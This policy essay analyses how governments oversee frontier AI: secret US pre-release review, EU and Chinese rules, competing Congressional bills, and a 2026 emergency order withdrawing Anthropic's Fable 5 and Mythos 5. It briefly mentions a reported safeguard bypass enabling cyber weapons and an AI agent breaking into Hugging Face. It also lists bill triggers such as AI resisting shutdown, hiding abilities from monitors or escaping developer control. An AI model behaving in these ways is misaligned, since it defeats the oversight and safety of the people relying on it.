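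In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the framework covers closed models, which companies run on their own servers, and exempts open models, which anyone can download.

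By October, the legal site Lawfare had called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The label fits if companies believe that releasing a model without the government's agreement will bring an export-control order. They will then wait for agreement although no statute requires it, and without the published tests, deadlines or appeals that normally come with a licence. In that case, the White House's denial could still be literally true. But the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes do not show that every release needs consent.

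There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that had the NSA's test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might show attackers what to try. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable. On secrecy, she says the government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

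The EU already does something similar for AI. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the authorities can also designate other models. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can work out in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold.

Secrecy also favours large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the biggest companies had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Smaller developers appear to benefit from the exemption for open models, but they cannot plan around it without seeing its terms. The exemption is also odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

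Some in Congress want the review to be compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk describes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

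That default protects companies from an agency that fails to act on an application. It also makes the public's protection depend on the agency's staffing. The 50 imagined testers could finish testing ten models in 60 days, so an eleventh submitted at the same time would go on sale unexamined.

### Penalties

A voluntary scheme has no legal penalty for a company that refuses to join or breaks its promises. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has much the same weakness, even though it is a statute. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes. Bad publicity probably matters more to a company that sells to banks and hospitals than to one whose customers want a model with few restrictions.

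A scheme without penalties can still be harsh, because a government can pressure companies with powers it holds for other purposes. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that the trusted-partner provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes his warning and points to the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has challenged in court. An export-control order can cost a company far more than a statutory fine, which has a stated offence and a maximum, and the reasons for the order may be secret.

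The EU has the clearest formal penalties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and require a company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Act postponed those fines until August 2026.

The Commission will find it harder to prove a breach. Its Code of Practice explains in detail how developers should handle systemic risks, but it binds only the companies that signed it, and legislators have since deleted the Commission's power to extend it to everyone. Companies that follow official technical standards would be legally presumed to comply, but the standards for general-purpose models are not yet complete. The Commission would therefore have to rely on the Act's general wording in a case against a company that has not signed the code.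 Enforcement of the Act as a whole also depends on national authorities in each member state.

### Testers who cannot give orders

In most countries, the people who test AI models cannot order anyone to change them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* provides the best evidence, and it is more carefully designed than most surveys of AI policy. It covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, found by searching official texts in June and July 2026. For each provision, it records who has a duty, to whom and with what legal force. It also records where the search found no rule, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The study covers written rules but not how officials apply them, and it excludes defence and national security.

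Almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on its findings. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to send the results to a named authority. In 46% of those provisions, a public authority does the assessment itself, but none of these duties applies specifically before release. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules in force that require AI providers to assess systemic risks.

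There is a good case for separating testing from enforcement, because a company may show more to testers who cannot fine it. But the arrangement fails when no other body acts on the results. If the UK institute's chemists found that a new model gives substantial help with a nerve agent, and the company disagreed and released it anyway, the institute could warn ministers and publish a report. Ministers have no AI licence to revoke, so they would have to look for another law that applies.

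When one body tests and another can order changes, the law therefore needs to connect them. The tester could have a duty to report serious findings to the second body, which could have a fixed time to act or explain why it will not. This would cost very little compared with the testing. The twenty-jurisdiction data suggest that most governments have not created even the first of these duties.

### What China's regulator does well, and what it cannot hear

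The Cyberspace Administration of China is the strongest of the four overseers. It is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the administration. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services.

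Parts of this system are better than the American one. The rules are public and compulsory, and companies know the pass mark. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must answer at least 90% of a random sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. It may also refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which is a sensible limit on excessive caution. Compulsory review has not crippled Chinese developers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American models.

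The problem is that the state counts some political speech as a danger. The same standard lists content that violates "core socialist values" first, ahead of discrimination and commercial misconduct. A chatbot that discusses the removal of the country's leaders fails the safety test. No independent court can strike out that category, and newspapers cannot campaign against it.

The administration's treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi shows how it uses its power outside AI. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the administration ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for mishandling personal data. It published a list of violations, and Didi may well have deserved the fine. But the administration also accused Didi of endangering national security and declined to give details because they were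 secret. Didi accepted the penalty, and outsiders could not check the national security accusation.

Such a state may also miss things that its officials and companies would rather not report. The economist Amartya Sen's main example was China's famine of 1958 to 1961, when local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors and there was no free press or opposition to contradict them. According to Sen, at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death.

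China's rulers hear plenty of complaints. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left much harsh criticism of the government on Chinese social media and mainly removed posts that might bring people together to act. So an AI regulator in China could well learn from a user's complaint that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

The overseer would be less likely to hear from employees acting together. The Blaze reports that workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to "deliberately pace" AI development. Chinese engineers who organised a similar letter would be acting collectively, which is what the censors try hardest to prevent. All this research concerns other subjects, so applying it to AI is an inference. Still, even a regulator with unlimited power to demand documents has to know which ones to ask for,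 and often only an insider can tell it.

### Three bills before Congress

American legislators are trying to replace the informal arrangement with a statute. The first proposal, the FRONTIER Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, in July 2026. The original version would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent verification organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. By early December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act had followed.

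*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All of them would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, including in emergencies, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how much the government prescribes.

| Bill | Who tests | What a developer has to satisfy |
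| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A licence, with approval before each release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal or outside use |

FRONTIER needs the fewest officials, but it leaves much to judgement. The July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the office's section-by-section summary, a company's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree about how many people's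 convenience outweighs a small chance of 50 deaths.

Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would turn the current informal practice into law. This would be formally stricter than the present system, but it could also be fairer to companies, because a licensing statute can set deadlines and provide a route of appeal.

SAFE AI would require the most staff, because the government would have to place evaluators in every covered company. The advantage is that evaluators would see models before the company uses them internally, which matters because an AI system that helps to write its successor can do damage without being sold. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources it puts into developing them, and require a specified level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

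This power would give the government more control over a company's work than any power in the other bills, and it would be easy to misuse. Limiting one company's rate of progress would greatly benefit its competitors. If Congress keeps the provision, the case for making CAISI publish its reasons is stronger for these limits than for an ordinary fine.

Timing is also a problem because the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, companies would face the main duties in July 2028. Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would first have to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten it by funding the hiring before the duties begin.

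Some other proposals would put a different agency in charge. The American AI Security Act relies on the NSA. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run evaluations and would require, within 360 days, a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could include a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Anthropic's draft bill would keep the Commerce Department in charge but require it to ask a federal judge before halting a model, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

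A new agency would start without the habits of an intelligence service or a department that promotes business, but also without staff, security clearances or secure computers. Congress has its own reasons to avoid the question. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

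## Emergency orders to withdraw a model

An overseer that needs 30 days to review a model can do little about a sudden danger. If someone found a prompt that made a popular chatbot give good instructions for making a nerve agent and posted it online, thousands of people could try it before the regulator even met. The main AI bills before Congress therefore include an emergency power to halt a model within hours and resolve disputes afterward.

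The power is practical because companies run most frontier models on their own servers and can switch them off. It is also easier to justify than most drastic powers. Because a company can restore a withdrawn model but nobody can undo a poisoning, it makes sense for officials to act on weaker evidence than they would need to impose a fine. Still, businesses that have built the model into their products and people who use it to defend computer systems lose it overnight. Officials also have to act when they know least, often on secret evidence, which makes a bad motive easy to hide.

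### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

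On Friday 12 June, at about 1 pm Washington time, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions. They mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Demir (2026) takes this from an Axios report with a single unnamed source, who called the company "we", so the 90-minute deadline should count as the company's account.

The next step is better documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its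 users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he told Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

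### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, summarised by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing. Amazon had money to lose by raising the alarm, which is a reason to take its warning seriously.

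Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. The company said the weakness was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. It complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's second account, adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, and named eight, including older and weaker ones of its own. Anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check this, and CAISI was well placed to do so. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That finding would be awkward for the Commerce Department, which CAISI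 belongs to, but would carry more weight from CAISI than from Anthropic.

One fact in the government's favor is that Anthropic evidently could do something about the weakness. In under three weeks, it built a screening system that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the system also stops more harmless coding requests. It is less clear whether Anthropic had refused to act. The Axios source said the company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could deal with it. Both accounts could be true if officials wanted the model withdrawn before they would explain why. A written request would have settled the question.

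Some people suspected revenge, because Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out, while Sacks denied any connection. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other models with similar abilities, but within weeks it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That looks more like general alarm than revenge, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

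### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, confidentially and without public rule-making, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The bureau had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

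The public could examine the legal grounds only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both weak. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted foreign nationals from all countries and named no such use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that leaves open what Anthropic was exporting.

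Under the export regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, never its weights or source code, and in 2016 the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is that a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Rozenshtein offers another argument, that some answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted the existing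 law was enough.

A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. (Congress has largely excluded export-control decisions from ordinary court review in any case.)

The choice of law also made the order's scope odd. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept Fable while a British hospital lost it. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown asks why a dangerous weakness would be safe in American hands. Rozenshtein adds that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

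### Security experts and allies

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the Amazon report. In her view, AI models have to be able to find flaws in this way because defenders need the same help as attackers. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

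Several allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut off their access. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that a week earlier the administration had issued a memorandum on military AI, under which no company should be able to disable a system that American forces depend on. The order subjected allies to the kind of cutoff that the memorandum was meant to prevent for American forces. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The law professor Christakis (2026) disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He thinks the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not aimed at Europe.

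Retailleau's conclusion does not depend on the motive, though, because a French hospital that loses its software for 19 days has the same problem whether the US government was malicious or clumsy.

### Five safeguards and what they cost

In June, the Commerce Department made the decision based on a private company's report. The developer heard about the evidence by word of mouth, and the public heard about it mostly from the developer. The department could reverse its own order and did so after 18 days, before any outside body had ruled on it.

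The easiest improvement is to require that an emergency order include written reasons. An official who must describe the danger and the evidence has to identify them first, and the company can use the description to start fixing the problem. Secret details can go in an annex for people with clearance. Drafting takes perhaps an hour or two, a delay that matters only in the most extreme emergencies.

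If an emergency order expires quickly, the government has to justify a longer halt, rather than the company having to prove that the halt should end. But a dangerous model could return to use because an office missed a deadline. Officials may also renew orders by habit, so each renewal should require new evidence.

A second signature helps only if the second official can refuse to sign. At the earlier error rates, one official approves 20% of abusive orders and blocks 10% of justified ones. If two officials decide independently and both must sign, they would approve 4% of abusive orders and block 19% of justified ones. If they rely on the same briefing in a quarter of cases, and so make the same decision in those cases, they would approve 8% of abusive orders. The order could take effect on one signature and lapse unless the second official signs within a day, which protects the public during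 that day and still gives the second official a veto.

Rapid review means a hearing within days before someone who did not issue the order. Requiring a judge's approval before any halt, as in Anthropic's draft bill, is safer for companies but slower, and a judge ruling at short notice has little choice but to trust whichever technical expert is available.

Of the possible checks, a public account published afterwards delays an emergency order the least. Officials can wait to publish it until the company has repaired the weakness, so that no one learns the technique from it. The account comes too late to help the company, but it lets outsiders compare orders, and it would leave a record if an official treated a friendly firm more gently.

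### The emergency clauses before Congress

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework by late July. The most detailed clauses are in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, and in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

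| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Over $100 million of computing to train, offered to others, with at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already occurred |
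| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None |
| First appeal | Hearing inside the department, decided within 30 days | Petition to the department, answered within 5 days |
| Court | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also face up to ten years in prison. In other respects the act would treat companies much better than the June letter did. The secretary would have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary judged in writing that the danger was too close. Each order would state its basis and the conditions for ending it. At a hearing, the company could see everything the secretary had relied on. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

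The bill sets a high threshold for an emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three ways a model can create a catastrophic risk: giving help with a weapon when that help is not otherwise publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If Anthropic was right that older public models could do what Fable did, this bill would not have justified the June order.

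The weaknesses are mostly in speed and independence. The secretary has to consult the under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice, so no second official has to approve an order. The secretary can also choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional grounds, a court cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so an 18-day order like the one in June might never reach a judge. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday 15 June, the department could have taken until 15 July to decide, two weeks after Fable came back.

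The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could therefore avoid the hearing by claiming a smaller risk and sending an export letter instead. Congress could close this gap by broadening the definition to cover every restriction on a frontier model made on safety or security grounds.

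The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem. Its list of incidents includes an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals that nobody gave it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The list does not include a discovered weakness that has not yet hurt anyone, so the secretary could probably not have issued the June order. The revenue test could also exempt a model released three days earlier, which had no revenue the previous year, unless the department applies the test to a whole family of models or changes it by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) casts doubt on whether the bill would even cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes structured testing and that incident began during an internal test.

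The appeal process is quick but favors the department. If the department does not answer a petition within five days, the law treats the silence as a refusal. The order has no end date, but it has to be proportionate. The secretary could suspend particular accounts instead of a whole system, and the company would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators.

MONITOR would require approval before each release, so much of the argument would happen before launch, but Fable 5 had been through government review and the trouble started three days after its launch. SAFE AI's emergency powers would take effect long before its other duties, so for a time the commerce secretary could halt a model without written government standards for judging it. A strict expiry rule for emergency orders would be most useful during that period.

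Senate negotiators considered letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), while Trump said existing powers were enough. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A separate bill from Senator John Kennedy would require a shutdown switch but let the company decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill on 16 September because he feared an open-ended rule would reach ordinary medical software. Kennedy's bill would avoid the risk of an abusive government order, but it would not help when the company disputes the danger, as Anthropic did.

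### June again, with a 72-hour limit

For example, the law could have required an emergency order to include written reasons, get a second signature from outside the Commerce Department within a day, and lapse after 72 hours unless renewed. It could also have required a judge to hear both sides within a week of any renewal.

At 1 pm on Friday 12 June the department sends Anthropic and CAISI the Amazon report with a page of reasons. It asks the company to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while officials check the report. Anthropic's real repair does something similar with the requests it blocks. If the company agrees, no order is needed. If it refuses, the secretary signs an order at 5:21 pm covering only cybersecurity requests, and everyone else keeps using Fable. On Saturday the national cyber director reads the same report and also signs the order.

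CAISI spends the weekend testing the technique on Fable and the older models. If the older models do just as well, the secretary has no grounds for renewal and the order ends at 5:21 pm on Monday. If Fable is more dangerous, the secretary renews the order for two weeks, and a judge hears both sides by 22 June. The order would then run until 29 June, almost as long as the real one, but it would be based on test results.

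The design depends on CAISI having staff available on a Saturday, which is doubtful on a budget of $15 million. It also needs a rule for tests that are unfinished on Monday. A single 72-hour extension would be reasonable for a software weakness, which testers can reproduce in an afternoon. It would be far too short for the nerve agent case, because comparing two groups of volunteers takes weeks, so one legal time limit would not suit both.

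## Protecting a regulator from political dismissal and pressure

The second signature in that 72-hour scheme offers little protection if the president can dismiss the signer for withholding it, as he now can. The national cyber director serves at the president's pleasure, and the head of CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who would already have signed the order. An overseer meant to resist pressure needs people who can refuse without losing their jobs.

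### What keeps an official in place

The first safeguard is the appointment process. The president usually nominates the members of an American commission and the Senate confirms them, so a president who wants a pliable regulator must find one the Senate will accept. But the president often picks the chair alone, and the chair largely controls the staff and the agenda.

Fixed terms stop a new president from replacing everyone at once, and staggered terms spread out the vacancies. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve for 14 years, and one term ends every two years, so a president can expect to fill two seats in four years. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, serve for seven years, so a president can expect to fill nearly three seats, and three make a majority. Both numbers can change if members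 leave early.

Party-balance rules put members of the opposition on a commission. At the FTC, no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. The minority commissioners cannot outvote the majority, but they see the agency's files and can publish dissents. A president can weaken the rule by leaving the minority's seats empty.

Removal rules decide whether a term means anything. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

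Politicians can also control a regulator less visibly, through its budget. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, while most agencies ask Congress for funds every year. An AI overseer could charge the companies it examines. That would protect its budget from Congress, but if three companies paid most of the fees, losing one could force it to cut a third of its testers.

Civil-service rules protect staff from dismissal for an unwelcome finding, though a manager can still move a tester to other work. A duty to publish protects the finding but not its author. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a weak jobs report, and President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. McEntarfer had a four-year term but no protection from removal.

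### Scoring independence from 0 to 1

Scholars score rules like these to compare institutions. In a well-known 1992 index, the economists Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the laws of 72 central banks on 16 items, each from 0 to 1. The items fall into four groups, weighted 20% for rules about the bank's governor, 15% for rules about who makes policy, 15% for the bank's objectives, and 50% for limits on lending to the government.

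Suppose a governor serves for seven years (0.75), the cabinet makes the appointment collectively (0.25), the government can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and the governor may hold no other government post (1). These four scores average 0.71. If a new law lets the government dismiss the governor at will, the dismissal score drops to 0, and so does the score for length of term, because a term that the appointer can cut short counts as 0 in the index. The group average falls to 0.31, but the bank's total score falls by only 0.08. A reader comparing only total scores could easily miss that the government can now threaten to dismiss the governor over any decision the bank makes.

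Half the weight in this index concerns lending to the government, which matters for inflation but not for AI. In 2002, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the method to regulators, using five equally weighted groups: the agency head, the board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. An index for AI overseers would need at least one more item, measuring whether their staff can see the secret evidence on which they rule.

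Cukierman and his colleagues scored the legal independence of central banks and also counted how often governments replaced the banks' governors. Argentina changed governors almost once a year between 1950 and 1989. In developing countries, this turnover predicted inflation but the legal score did not.

Stronger legal protection can attract political interference. In a 2016 study of more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries, the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed where the agency had more formal independence. This makes sense, since a minister who cannot give a regulator orders has good reason to appoint an ally. Martino Maggetti, who compared 16 European regulators in 2007, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in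 practice.

### The evidence from central banks

Central banks provide most of the evidence that independence improves results. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the economic argument for it in 1977, which is that governments cannot credibly make some promises, such as a promise to keep inflation low. In a simple version, inflation of π per cent causes the public a loss of π²/2. Each point of inflation above what people expected brings a gain of *b*, because firms hire more when prices outrun wages. A government that takes expectations as given raises inflation until the marginal loss, π, equals the gain, *b*. But workers and firms foresee this and expect inflation of *b* per cent, so the country gets that inflation without the extra hiring. An official who ignored the temptation would deliver zero inflation and leave the public better off by *b*²/2.

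In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence with economic results in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They averaged two earlier indices of independence, on a scale where the most independent banks scored 4. Germany and Switzerland both scored 4 and had average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand scored 1 and had 7.6%, and Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5%. Independence appeared to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment, since it had no visible relationship with either.

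That pattern is strong, but the sample is very small and the relationship may not be causal. Adam Posen argued that a financial industry that opposes inflation can produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade and political instability.

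Later data let researchers compare the same country before and after a reform. Davide Romelli's index of central bank independence covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and uses 42 criteria. Such comparisons control for lasting differences between countries, but a government that makes its central bank independent may also be tightening its budget, which can itself reduce inflation. Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson found in 2008 that reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate constraints on their rulers. Where rulers faced few constraints, they could ignore the reform, and where they faced many, policy was already fairly good. The effect of legal protection for an AI overseer might well follow the same pattern.

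The best recent estimate of how political pressure on the Federal Reserve affects the US economy comes from Thomas Drechsel, who used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count their contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because presidents also call when the economy is in trouble, Drechsel used Nixon's well-documented campaign for low interest rates before the 1972 election to separate pressure from other contact. He estimated in 2024 that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 8% with no lasting gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one president. Arthur Burns, the chairman Nixon pressured, already had removal protection, so the episode also shows the limits of legal protection.

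### Does AI safety have an inflation target?

The broken-promise argument also applies well to AI. A government may announce that it will halt any model that gives substantial help with a nerve agent, then hesitate when the model has 200 million users and the company employs many of a senator's donors. Companies that expect this will spend less on precautions. An overseer with no stake in the company's popularity would make the threat believable.

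An AI overseer's performance is harder to measure than a central bank's. Statisticians publish inflation every month, so anybody can compare it with the target, but the harm that most worries AI overseers is rare. Suppose Congress tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, or about one a century. An overseer that let the risk rise to 5% a year would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for one that met the target. The public could not tell the two apart by their records before a catastrophe happened.

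An inflation target is also two-sided, since a central bank can miss it by being too strict. An AI overseer judged only on disasters would have a strong incentive to block too much. China's refusal standard, which sets both a minimum and a maximum, comes closer to a two-sided target than anything in the American bills.

The useful part of the central-bank model is probably its division of labour. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the bank chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the 2% target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. For AI, a legislature could decide how much help with a nerve agent is too much, and scientists protected from political dismissal could test whether a model exceeds that limit and publish the result. The scientists could also have narrower targets, such as reproducing a reported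 weakness within two days.

An AI regulator probably needs less insulation from political pressure than the Federal Reserve has. The testers need the most protection, because a false measurement distorts every decision based on it. The official who decides how much risk the public should bear needs less, since experts have no special claim to settle that question. The two roles overlap somewhat, because whoever chooses the tests also influences which dangers count, as with the NSA's hacking benchmark.

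### Trump v. Slaughter

American law now allows much less protection than it did at the start of 2026. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's removal rule, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created dozens of bodies on the same model, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no fault and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

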